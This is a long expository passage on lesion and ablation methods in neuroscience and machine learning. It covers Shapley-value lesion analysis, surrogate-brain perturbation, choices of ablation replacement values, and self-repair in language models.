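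A neuroscientist who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that those parts specialise in one behaviour. Two groups of transistors, each necessary for a different game, would form a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs behaviour X but not Y, while damage to another impairs Y but not X. Neuroscientists often take this to show that the two parts contribute independently.

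Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to one game, because transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game. Suppose that a transistor helps the chip to add two numbers, and that only one of the games needs that addition to start. Disabling the transistor would stop only that game. The lesion would correctly show which game needs the transistor, but not that the transistor is part of an adding circuit.

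Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) object in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* that microprocessors differ fundamentally from biological tissue. Engineers design a chip so that the same circuits serve every program, whereas brains have regions that mostly serve vision, hearing or movement, so lesions may be more informative in brains. Starting a game is also a crude measure of behaviour, and an experimenter who had tested arithmetic separately might have come closer to the truth. Some failures on the chip may therefore not recur in a brain. But the inference that Jonas and Kording criticised, that a part necessary for one behaviour is specialised for that behaviour, is invalid in any system.

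### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag suspected that disabling one element at a time was part of the problem. To test this, they chose an artificial network small enough to lesion in many combinations. The network plays the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and avoids their fire.

An evolutionary program produced the network's wiring. It started with simple random networks, altered their neurons, connections and weights over many generations, and bred from those that scored highest. The network that Fakhar and Hilgetag selected has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons receive a compressed description of the last two frames of the game (one frame would not show which way a shot is travelling), and six represent the possible actions. In the paper, the input neurons have negative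 numbers and the others are numbered from 0 upwards.

The network plays poorly. Its mean score is 337, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. It does use its inputs, though, since its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it random numbers instead. Its score fell to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

The researchers first lesioned each neuron by cutting its connections, and let the damaged network play thousands of games. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 lowered the score considerably, removing neuron 4 or −5 raised it, and removing most of the others made little difference. They then cut each connection separately. Contrary to their expectation, the important connections did not always belong to the important neurons. Cutting the connection from −1 to 4 lowered the score, although removing neuron 4 had raised it. The most damaging cut was to a connection from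 neuron 0 to itself, but removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections had barely changed the score.

Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out why by inspecting the network. Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 strongly excites neuron 0, but neuron 0 also has a negative connection to itself, which limits its activity so that other actions can be selected. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stays still until an alien shoots it. If the connection from −4 is also cut, nothing excites neuron 0 and the score recovers. Cutting only the connection from −4 is harmless, because the self-connection was already cancelling its effect.

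This is a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first. Neuroscientists first observed a version of it, the Sprague effect, in cats and later in people. One theory is that two regions compete by inhibiting each other. Damage to one leaves the other too dominant, and damaging the second restores the balance. In a living brain, physiological changes after injury might also contribute. They cannot explain the effect in this network, whose weights were fixed, so competition alone is enough to produce it.

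Evolution produced this clumsy wiring by adding a connection to cancel the harmful input from −4 rather than removing the input. It is hard to say how often larger networks contain similar arrangements, and Fakhar and Hilgetag leave the question open. Lesioning one element at a time will miss such arrangements, because the evidence appears only when two elements are lesioned together.

### Sharing credit among combinations

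Testing every combination of lesions produces too many results to read one by one. Fakhar and Hilgetag summarised them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. An element's Shapley value is its average contribution to performance over all the orders in which the elements could be added.

To calculate it, let v(S) be the score when the elements in set S are working and all the others are lesioned. Start with everything lesioned and restore the elements one at a time in some order. When element *i* comes back, its contribution is the change in the score. With *n* elements there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the Shapley value is the mean contribution over all of them:

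φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all orders, and in each order S is the set of elements restored before *i*. The rule gives two interchangeable elements the same value and gives zero to an element that never affects the score. The values add up to the difference between the intact system's score and its score with every element lesioned.

Suppose two redundant units, A and B, can each do the whole job, so the score is 1 if at least one is working and 0 if neither is. Lesioning either one alone doesn't change the score, so single-site lesions make both look useless. In the Shapley calculation, the units are restored one at a time. The first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a value of 0.5.

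In a paradoxical case, the score is 1 when the system is intact, 0 without A, 1 without B, and 0.8 without both. There are two possible orders for A and B.

| Order of restoring | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A behaves like the self-connection of neuron 0, and B like the input from −4. Single-site lesions would make A look indispensable and B irrelevant. The Shapley values are 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, and the negative value correctly suggests that B can do harm. But removing B from the intact system would not improve the score, which stays at 1. B's negative value comes entirely from the case where A is already missing.

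A Shapley value also doesn't show which elements interact. To find interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag took what two elements contribute as a pair and subtracted what each contributes while the other is lesioned. In the redundant example, the pair contributes 1 and each unit alone also contributes 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the negative sign indicates overlap. In the paradoxical example, the pair contributes 0.2, A alone contributes 0.2, and B alone contributes −0.8. The interaction is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.8, which means the pair contributes more than the sum of what A and B contribute alone.

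### The cost of lesioning many parts at once

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of elements grows. The network's 19 neurons allow 524,288 combinations of lesions, and its 51 connections allow more than 2 quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore drew 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. Each order gives one contribution for every element, and the average of an element's contributions is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

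This came to about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. The network played 16 games with each, so analyzing its 19 neurons and 51 connections took more than a million games. Halving the random error would take four times as many orders, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For the pairwise interactions, which each require several Shapley calculations, the researchers reduced the number of orders to 100. They then kept only unusually large interactions. The cutoff they used, which they admit was arbitrary, affects how many paradoxical effects they found.

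Among the connections, the self-connection of neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, and the connection from −4 had a large negative one. The strongest interaction was between these two, so the analysis directly identified the pair that explained the puzzle. Among the neurons, neuron 0 had the highest value, although it had seemed unimportant in the single-site lesions.

That last result is less convincing than the ranking of connections. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network did almost no harm, so its high Shapley value must come from networks in which other neurons were also missing. The paper attributes the value to the self-connection. But silencing the whole neuron also cuts off the input from −4, so the freezing mechanism doesn't obviously explain why the neuron matters so much. Most of the combinations in a Shapley calculation are heavily damaged networks, where a part's role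 may differ from its role in normal operation.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the network's neurons. These changes had no association with the Shapley values, although the lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most. Two measurements of the same single lesions can therefore agree, and seem to confirm the single-site ranking, while both miss an interaction that only a double lesion would expose.

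Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single-site lesions are better for testing a specific hypothesis than for drawing a map. They note that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, but not what it computes. They found the explanation by examining the activity of the neurons that the analysis had singled out.

### From scores to influence between parts

The same calculation can estimate how much each part of a system influences every other part, if we replace the game score with the activity of a chosen part. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) did this with simulations of the human brain in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*. Their main model combined the average wiring of 70 healthy young adults with a simple equation for the activity of each region. They chose one region as the target, lesioned combinations of the others, recorded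 how the target's activity changed, and repeated this for every target. The whole process took about seven billion combinations of lesions.

Regions influenced many others they were not directly connected to, and the most influential regions were highly connected hubs. The researchers obtained nearly the same map when they used more complicated equations for the regions, so the arrangement of connections mattered more in these models than the rules each region followed. In their term "optimal influence", "optimal" refers to the mathematical solution to the problem of dividing credit, and the result is not evidence that signals in a real brain travel optimally.

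These values also don't predict the effect of stimulating a region, as the three-unit network from the first section shows. There, A is 1, B = 2A and C = B − 1.5A. The activity of C is 0.5 when A and B both work, −1.5 when only A works, and 0 when A is lesioned, because B then has no input. A contributes −1.5 without B and 0.5 with B, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. B contributes 0 without A and 2 with A, so its value is 1. A's value is negative even though stimulating A would raise C, because C = 0.5A when B is intact.

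The total influence of A on C was 0.5 and the direct influence was −1.5. A's Shapley value is −0.5, because A gets all of its direct influence plus half of the 2 that passes through B, and B gets the other half. This is a sensible way to share responsibility for C's current activity, but an experimenter who wants to predict the effect of stimulation needs the total influence, because raising A would raise C even though A's Shapley value is negative.

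### Perturbing a surrogate brain

Fakhar and colleagues wrote their equations by hand and then adjusted them to data. Another approach is to train an artificial network to predict brain recordings and then perturb that network instead of the brain. Researchers can stimulate every region of this surrogate brain, whereas surgeons can stimulate only a few sites in a patient.

*Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, introduced Neural Perturbational Inference in 2025. For each person, the researchers train a small network on recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The network learns to predict the next image from the previous three. The researchers then fix its weights and slightly raise the activity of one region in the input. The difference between the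 network's new prediction and its original one is the estimated influence of that region on all the others. Repeating this for each region produces a complete perturbation map. For small increases, dividing each entry by the size of the increase gives the Jacobian of the trained network. An fMRI scanner takes much longer to record an image than neurons take to pass on a signal, so one step of prediction can cover many relays in the brain.

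Luo and colleagues first tested the method on simulated systems that they could also perturb directly. In one test, they trained a surrogate only on activity generated by an artificial network with random weights. They then compared the surrogate's perturbation map with the original network's. The two maps correlated at 0.95, well above the result for Granger causality. The surrogate needed more data as the number of regions grew. In another test, on simulated scans of networks with five to ten regions, the method distinguished connected pairs from unconnected ones almost perfectly. It also outperformed Granger causality on a simulated brain with 66 regions, which is closer to the intended use.

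They then applied it to scans of 800 people, dividing each brain into 360 regions. When they let the surrogates run on their own predictions, the correlations between regions matched those in the real recordings almost exactly (r = 0.97). The average map also correlated at 0.86 with a map from a separate set of participants. Both figures are reassuring about the training, but neither tests the causal claim. The first only compares functional connectivity in simulated and real activity, and the second could be high even if the method made the same mistake every time.

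A much better test uses measurements from 613 people with epilepsy, whose doctors stimulated their brains through implanted electrodes and recorded the responses elsewhere in the brain. Across the whole brain, the surrogates' map correlated with these responses at 0.33, compared with 0.20 for ordinary functional connectivity, which needs no surrogate.

Luo and colleagues conclude that their map "accurately reflects" the paths that stimulation takes, which is a stronger claim than their results support. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in the responses, and one of 0.20 for 4%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from differences between the datasets rather than from the method. The stimulation data came from different people, who had epilepsy, and electrodes record fast electrical signals while fMRI tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, so even a perfect method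 would be unlikely to reach a correlation of 1. The map is a useful improvement over functional connectivity, but the drop from 0.95 in a simulated network to 0.33 in brains is a reason to treat any single entry in such a map as a hypothesis.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong wiring

A surrogate learns to predict, and accurate predictions do not guarantee correct wiring. As long as nobody intervenes in the three-unit network, three different models predict C without error:

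C = B − 1.5A

C = 0.5A

C = 0.25B

The first model is the real rule, so raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises C by 1. The second model predicts no change, and the third predicts a rise of 0.25. No amount of passive recording can show which model is right, because B is always twice A in the recordings. Real recordings are noisier and rarely this ambiguous, but strongly correlated regions create a milder form of the same problem.

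Lueckmann and colleagues studied how serious this problem can be in a more realistic system, a simulated larval zebrafish with a body, eyes and a circuit for following moving stripes. They modelled 36 units of this circuit in three groups. The first receives visual signals, the second combines signals from the two eyes, and the third controls swimming and turning. Since they had the simulation's equations, they could calculate its true Jacobian and compare it with that of any model fitted to the simulated activity.

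The researchers had a language model write candidate programs to predict the fish's neural activity. They trained and scored each program, and the language model revised the more promising ones, up to a limit of 500 programs. They trained the programs on three patterns of moving stripes and held out a fourth. They ran the search twice. The second time, they told the language model which units connect to which, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

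The next table compares the best-scoring model from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1. The Jacobian error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's entries and the true ones. For the last row, the researchers set units to full activity and measured how well the model followed their return to rest.

| Error (lower is better) | Without the wiring diagram | With the wiring diagram |
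|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar stripes | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction, new stripes | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a sudden push, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Both models were almost perfect on familiar stripes, but the model without the wiring diagram had largely the wrong mechanism. In the true circuit, units in the second group take their input from the first group and do not influence one another. This model instead predicted the second group's activity mostly from that group's own activity a moment earlier. That works well because activity changes little in a millisecond, but it fails when new input arrives from the eyes.

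The wiring diagram helped greatly, but it also revealed part of the answer. The instructions stated that the second group has no connections within itself, which ruled out the first model's main mistake in advance. The second model did well at recovering the sign and relative strength of the connections between the first and second groups by itself. The simulation was also unusually favourable, since the researchers recorded every unit without noise. The worm atlas suggests that a wiring diagram might be a less reliable guide in a real brain, because some signals travel outside the wiring.

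Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models by their predictions for unfamiliar stimuli, reasoning that a model with the right mechanism should generalise. Their own results suggest that this test is useful but not sufficient. The 50 best models from the search without a wiring diagram had a median error of only 0.008 on the new stripes, less than 1% of the range of activity, but their median Jacobian error was 7.58, hardly better than that of the model in the table. Many of these models therefore predicted activity for the new stripes accurately without having learned the true connections.

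The researchers calculated each Jacobian with all the units equally active and no visual input, a state that would not have occurred in the models' training. A model could therefore do badly in the comparison of Jacobians even if it is accurate about ordinary states. But stimulation also pushes a brain into unusual states, so a surrogate that is accurate only about ordinary ones is of limited use for predicting the effects of stimulation.

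A model with the correct mechanism can also predict badly. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit its past activity but withheld the signals from the eyes, it predicted worse than simply assuming that nothing would change. The simulated activity faded without visual input, whereas the fish was still watching stripes. A researcher who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the correct one. This matters for surrogates trained on fMRI, because scans of a resting person do not record all of the brain's external input.

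### Choosing informative perturbations

If several models fit the passive recordings, a researcher can choose a perturbation for which they predict different results. In the three-unit network, nudging B at random while recording all three units would be enough, because only the true rule would still predict C.

Some nudges are more informative than others. Suppose that a researcher fits a linear rule for C to T recordings that contain some noise. The expected error in the estimated connections, squared and added up, is approximately

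(variance of the noise / T) × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + …)

Each μ is the variance of the recorded activity along one independent direction (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), and there are as many directions as units feeding into C. Because the formula adds the reciprocals of these variances, the error depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies least. If activity does not vary at all in one direction, that μ is zero, its reciprocal is infinite, and the connections cannot be estimated.

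Without intervention, A and B vary only together, so one μ is zero. If A varies naturally with a variance of 1 and the researcher adds random nudges to B, also with a variance of 1, the two values of μ are 5.83 and 0.17, and their reciprocals add up to 6. Doubling the size of the nudges to B reduces this sum to 2.25. Doubling the natural swings in A instead adds far more activity overall but reduces the sum only to 5.25, because most of the extra activity goes into the direction in which A and B already moved together.

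Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps moving a system in all of its directions. In a brain, this could mean stimulating a region whose activity normally fades quickly, or a hub that passes the disturbance on to many other regions. For a system that tends to oscillate, it could mean stimulating at several of its natural rhythms. But the best choice depends on the wiring, which the experimenter is trying to find out. The experimenter can estimate the wiring roughly from passive recordings, design a perturbation for that estimate, and use the new recordings to improve both.

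The formula assumes that influences are linear, that the researcher has recorded every relevant part of the system, and that the researcher knows where the stimulation enters it. Experiments on brains seldom meet all three conditions. If a neuron's response levels off at high activity, for example, strong stimulation will make its influence appear weaker than it normally is. Collecting more data reduces random error but not this kind of error, so the researcher may get a precise estimate from the wrong model. A perturbation designed to measure one model's connections may also be poor at exposing that model's faults, so it is worth leaving some perturbations out of the fitting and checking whether the model can predict their effects.

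## Removing parts of trained networks

In 1974, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed removing parts of speech-recognition systems to find out what each part does. He called this ablation, as Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*. He argued that even when engineers have designed every component, they don't always know how much each one contributes. In the 1980s, researchers who modelled the mind with small neural networks noticed that damage usually reduced a network's performance gradually instead of stopping it from working. They called this graceful degradation.

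Two studies from Germany later copied the methods of neuroscience more closely. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), Lillian and colleagues trained a network from scratch five times to guide a robot moving a metal loop along a bent wire. They divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of units, set each group to zero in turn, and compared the movements the network chose for 24 images. Removing a given group shifted the chosen movement in the same direction for every image, and no single removal destroyed the ability to make a movement. The groups fell into six types by their effects, and each type appeared in at least four of the five networks.

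The researchers saw this as localisation of function, as in the human brain, but the evidence is weak. The six types scored only 0.31 on a measure of how distinct clusters are, which runs from −1 to 1. The layer is also so close to the output that a group can do little except push each movement up or down.

A year later, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) published *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, which it did correctly 94.6% of the time, and then removed the 20 units in its first hidden layer one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network unable to read most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points and mainly affected 1s. Removing any one of four others had little effect. One removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved accuracy on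 5s by 5.7 points, perhaps because training had made the network misread some 5s in order to read more of the other digits correctly.

Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s, digits it had classified correctly when only one of the two units was missing. Removing the units one at a time had therefore not revealed what they did, as with the redundant pair in the previous section.

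### Two purposes of ablation

Most "ablation studies" in machine learning instead test whether a new component is worth including. An engineer trains one network with the component and another without it, and reports that the first performs better. This justifies the design choice but reveals little about what the component does in the trained network, because the network without it had all of training to find another solution.

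Hütten and colleagues show how much the results of the two kinds of ablation can differ. They studied detection transformers, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and label them. An encoder first combines information from across the image. A decoder then uses a set of learned vectors, called queries, to find objects in the encoder's output. The designers of DETR, the first such network, had reported that leaving out the encoder's blocks lowered precision by 3.9 points, while taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected damage to the decoder to impair the trained network most.

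They set random portions of the attention weights to zero, from 5% to 50%, and repeated each experiment with 100 random selections. (Attention lets one part of an image or text draw on information from another.) The result was the reverse of what they expected. Damaging half of the encoder's weights lowered the score for placing boxes by 39 points and the score for naming objects by 29. The same damage to the attention through which the decoder reads the encoder's output lowered the score for placing boxes by 26 points, and damage to the attention among the queries had almost no effect. The two sets of experiments used different scores and removed different things, so the sizes aren't comparable. But the change in order makes sense, because a network trained without an encoder can learn to do some of the encoder's work elsewhere, which a finished network can't do.

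Two later designs withstood damage better than DETR. Deformable DETR lost about half as much performance when the researchers damaged its encoder. The performance of DINO, the newest design, barely changed when they zeroed 30% of the attention weights in any one block. Hütten and colleagues credit a training rule that links neighbouring decoder blocks and seems to spread knowledge among them. This explanation is a guess, since DINO differs from the other designs in several ways and they did not retrain it without that rule.

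The researchers retrained DINO without the learned content of its queries. This content had looked useless because removing it from the finished network slightly improved the naming of objects. When they trained a network with the content fixed at zero, it named objects better than a normally trained one (86.9% against 85.5%) but placed boxes slightly worse (81.1% against 81.6%). They suspect that the queries help early in training and that the network later stops relying on them. If so, ablating the finished network could not have revealed how the queries had helped.

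### What to put in place of the missing part

Later layers still need an input when an experimenter removes a part, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for its activation. There are five common choices:

- Zero is the simplest, but the part may never produce zero in normal operation.
- The mean is the part's average activation over many inputs.
- A value from another input is one that the part really produces, but it carries information about the wrong input. The experimenter can draw the other input at random (resample ablation) or write one that differs only in the relevant detail (counterfactual ablation).
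- Noise, which the experimenter adds to the original activation, blurs the information without removing all of it.
- An optimised constant is the single value that does the least harm on average. A computer finds it by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step.

A small example shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units, P and Q. Over four inputs, P produces 4, 4, 4 and 8, while Q produces −2, −2, 2 and 2. We replace the value of one unit at a time and measure the average size of the change in the network's output.

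| Replacement | Importance of P | Importance of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean (5 for P, 0 for Q) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Value from one of the other three inputs | 2 | 2.67 |
| Noise of +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best constant (4 for P, 0 for Q) | 1 | 2 |

Replacing a unit's activation with zero makes P look more than twice as important as Q, but replacing it with the best constant makes Q look twice as important as P. This is because P has a large activation that is nearly the same for every input. Zeroing counts all of that activation, while the other methods count only how it varies across inputs. With noise, however, both units score exactly the size of the noise, which the experimenter chooses, so the score doesn't measure the importance of either unit.

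*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, explains such differences by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Experimenters who want to know how much a part matters need to measure deletion, and spoofing makes the part seem more important than it is.

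Their solution is the optimised constant. If M is the network and M(x, a) is its output for input x when the experimenter fixes the part's activation at a, the best constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x)

On average, no replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average harm can't be lower than that of its best constant. Any additional harm from using zero, the mean or a random value must therefore come from spoofing.

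Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11% as much harm as substituting zero, 18% as much as substituting the value from a random input, and 33% as much as substituting the mean. By this measure, most of the harm found by the standard methods was spoofing. Ranking components by the harm from the best constant also gave nearly the same order as ranking them with carefully written counterfactual sentences (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero).

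The best constant can also mislead. Because the computer optimises it for one task, it can supply anything that all the task's inputs have in common. A part that contributes the same indispensable signal every time would therefore score zero. That score would correctly show that the part carries no information about each input, but it would wrongly suggest that the network could work without it.

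### Whether selective units matter

Neuroscientists have long looked for neurons that respond to one kind of thing, and many researchers describe artificial units in the same way, as a "cat unit" or a "sentiment unit". Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measure how selective a unit in an image classifier is with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest − rest) / (highest + rest)

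"Highest" is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and "rest" is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to cats scores 1.

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues removed single units from image classifiers and concluded, from this and other tests, that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Later studies disagreed, as Leavitt and Morcos recount. One team got the same result when it removed single units, but when it removed many units cumulatively, it found evidence that selectivity helps. Another found that removing a selective unit impairs performance on particular classes, though not always the class the unit prefers, and that gains on other classes can hide the loss in the overall score. Studies of language models also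 conflicted.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that removing single units was the wrong experiment. Apart from the problem of redundancy, ablation takes a unit away from a network that developed with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. They changed the training instead, adding a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises):

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

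A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy on new images by over 2%. In another, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change in accuracy of only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network perform worse. The researchers also checked that the same selectivity had not shifted into combinations of units.

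This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without selective units, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks make no use of the selective units they have. The retrained networks learned a different solution, as a network does when an engineer builds it without a particular component.

A language model's performance can depend heavily on selective units. To find the language areas of a person's brain, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied this localizer to language models by comparing each unit's activation for the two kinds of text. Removing the units it identified severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

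The random units are an essential control, because removing enough units of any kind will damage a network. A stricter control would match them to the sentence-responsive units in activity as well as number. Units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active than average, and if so, setting them to zero could do more harm for the same reason that it made P look important.

### Removing experts from Mixtral

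Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations of removals, to study a network of 19 neurons (see the previous section). In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by their count. Each of its 32 layers contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses two of them for each token. This gave the researchers 256 experts to remove, a manageable number for a model this large.

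They scored the model on nine tasks: addition, subtraction and multiplication of large numbers, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. They then sampled 1,000 random orders of the experts. The calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor, even after they reduced the precision of the weights to speed it up.

One expert in the first layer was important for every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing any of the other seven experts in that layer had no large effect. In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task mostly mattered for the others too. In later layers, the experts that mattered for arithmetic differed from those that mattered for languages or capitals.

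The researchers next ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and removed some from either the bottom or the top of the list. This time they tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%.

| Experts removed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The least important one | Slightly higher |
| The 5 least important | Down 4% on average |
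| The 70 least important | Down 14% |
| One of the most important | Down about as much as for the 70 |
| The 40 most important | Zero |

Mixtral can evidently lose more than a quarter of its experts and still solve many of the problems, but it is less clear that the top 40 specialize in arithmetic. The ranking was based on sums, not on GSM8K, so it did predict performance on a new test. But the early experts matter for every task, and a model without them might fail at word problems because it can no longer process the text. Dixit and colleagues did not report how removing the same 40 experts affected the other tasks, which would have helped show whether those experts specialize in arithmetic.

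Training partly determines how concentrated a network's abilities are. Dixit and colleagues trained small digit-reading networks with 200 hidden units, some of them with a penalty on large weights. Without their 40 most important units, the penalised networks did no better than guessing, while the others still read about half of the digits correctly. The researchers could not always have found the important units from the weights alone, because in unpenalised networks with just enough units for the task, the size of a unit's weights barely correlated with its Shapley value.

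### How researchers found self-repair

An ablation can also understate a part's importance because later parts of the network compensate for its loss. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) took over when others were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named the phenomenon and investigated it in a model with seven billion parameters.

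McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer (the score the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities). The total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts. Since removing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers, they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller in most layers.

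To find out why, they compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the removal. When they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the same answer's logit more than before. Some late layers of another type, called MLPs, normally lower the leading answer's logit, and after the removal they lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the changes were strongest.

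A toy model in the paper shows why the distinction between these changes matters. The output is y = x + f, where x is the part under test and f is a later part that responds to it. If f is always −x, it cancels x, and y is zero with or without x. If f is zero while x is working and supplies the missing amount when x is removed, f is a backup. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x has no effect on y in the first case and normally produces all of y in the second.

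Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the search from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very irregular. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on the next. In the second case, removing the head improved the prediction.

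Part of the repair comes from a step that most researchers had treated as a technicality. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head that pushed in the same direction as the other components makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows. If nothing else reacts,

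change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% shift makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other component has responded to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the replacement value. In one head that they examined closely, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they used a value from other text and in every case when they used zero.

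The rest comes from later components changing their output. Some MLPs erase less after a removal, through a few neurons that differ from prompt to prompt.

### Why networks have self-repair

Users don't remove heads from working models, so it is puzzling that training prepares models for this. Some researchers suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that disables random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favour networks with backups.

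Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, though they describe their evidence for it as preliminary. Under this hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the current guess. If one layer's improvement is missing, later layers make some of that correction. Self-repair would then be a side effect and would not require dedicated backups.

More recent work suggests that some of what looks like repair is a normal part of the computation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer cancelled part of what the previous one had added. Layers further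 apart did not oppose each other like this. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution, and the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. On this account, as in the erasing case of the toy model, removing a layer also removes the correction that would have followed. The output therefore changes by less than the layer's direct effect, even though no other part of the network has taken over its function.

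It can't explain all self-repair, though, because researchers first saw attention heads take over from one another in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

### Repair without relearning

The songbirds and mice that recovered from brain damage had hours or days to adjust or relearn. In an ablated language model, self-repair happens within a single run, so it can only use circuits that were already there.

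Dividing by the size of the residual stream is a little like homeostasis in the birds. Both bring activity back towards its usual level without restoring the missing information, though homeostasis took days and the division is immediate. When another attention layer takes over, it is more like a second brain area that can already do the job.

To imitate relearning, a researcher has to resume training. Meyes and colleagues did this with VGG-19, a larger image classifier. They removed a quarter of the filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) from one of its two most important layers. One more pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. When they alternated removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, accuracy still recovered to within 4 points of the original.

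An experimenter who tested only the retrained network might have concluded that most of this layer was dispensable, even though the first removal had greatly reduced performance. Researchers who study animals that have recovered from lesions risk making the same mistake.

### What it means for a part to be necessary

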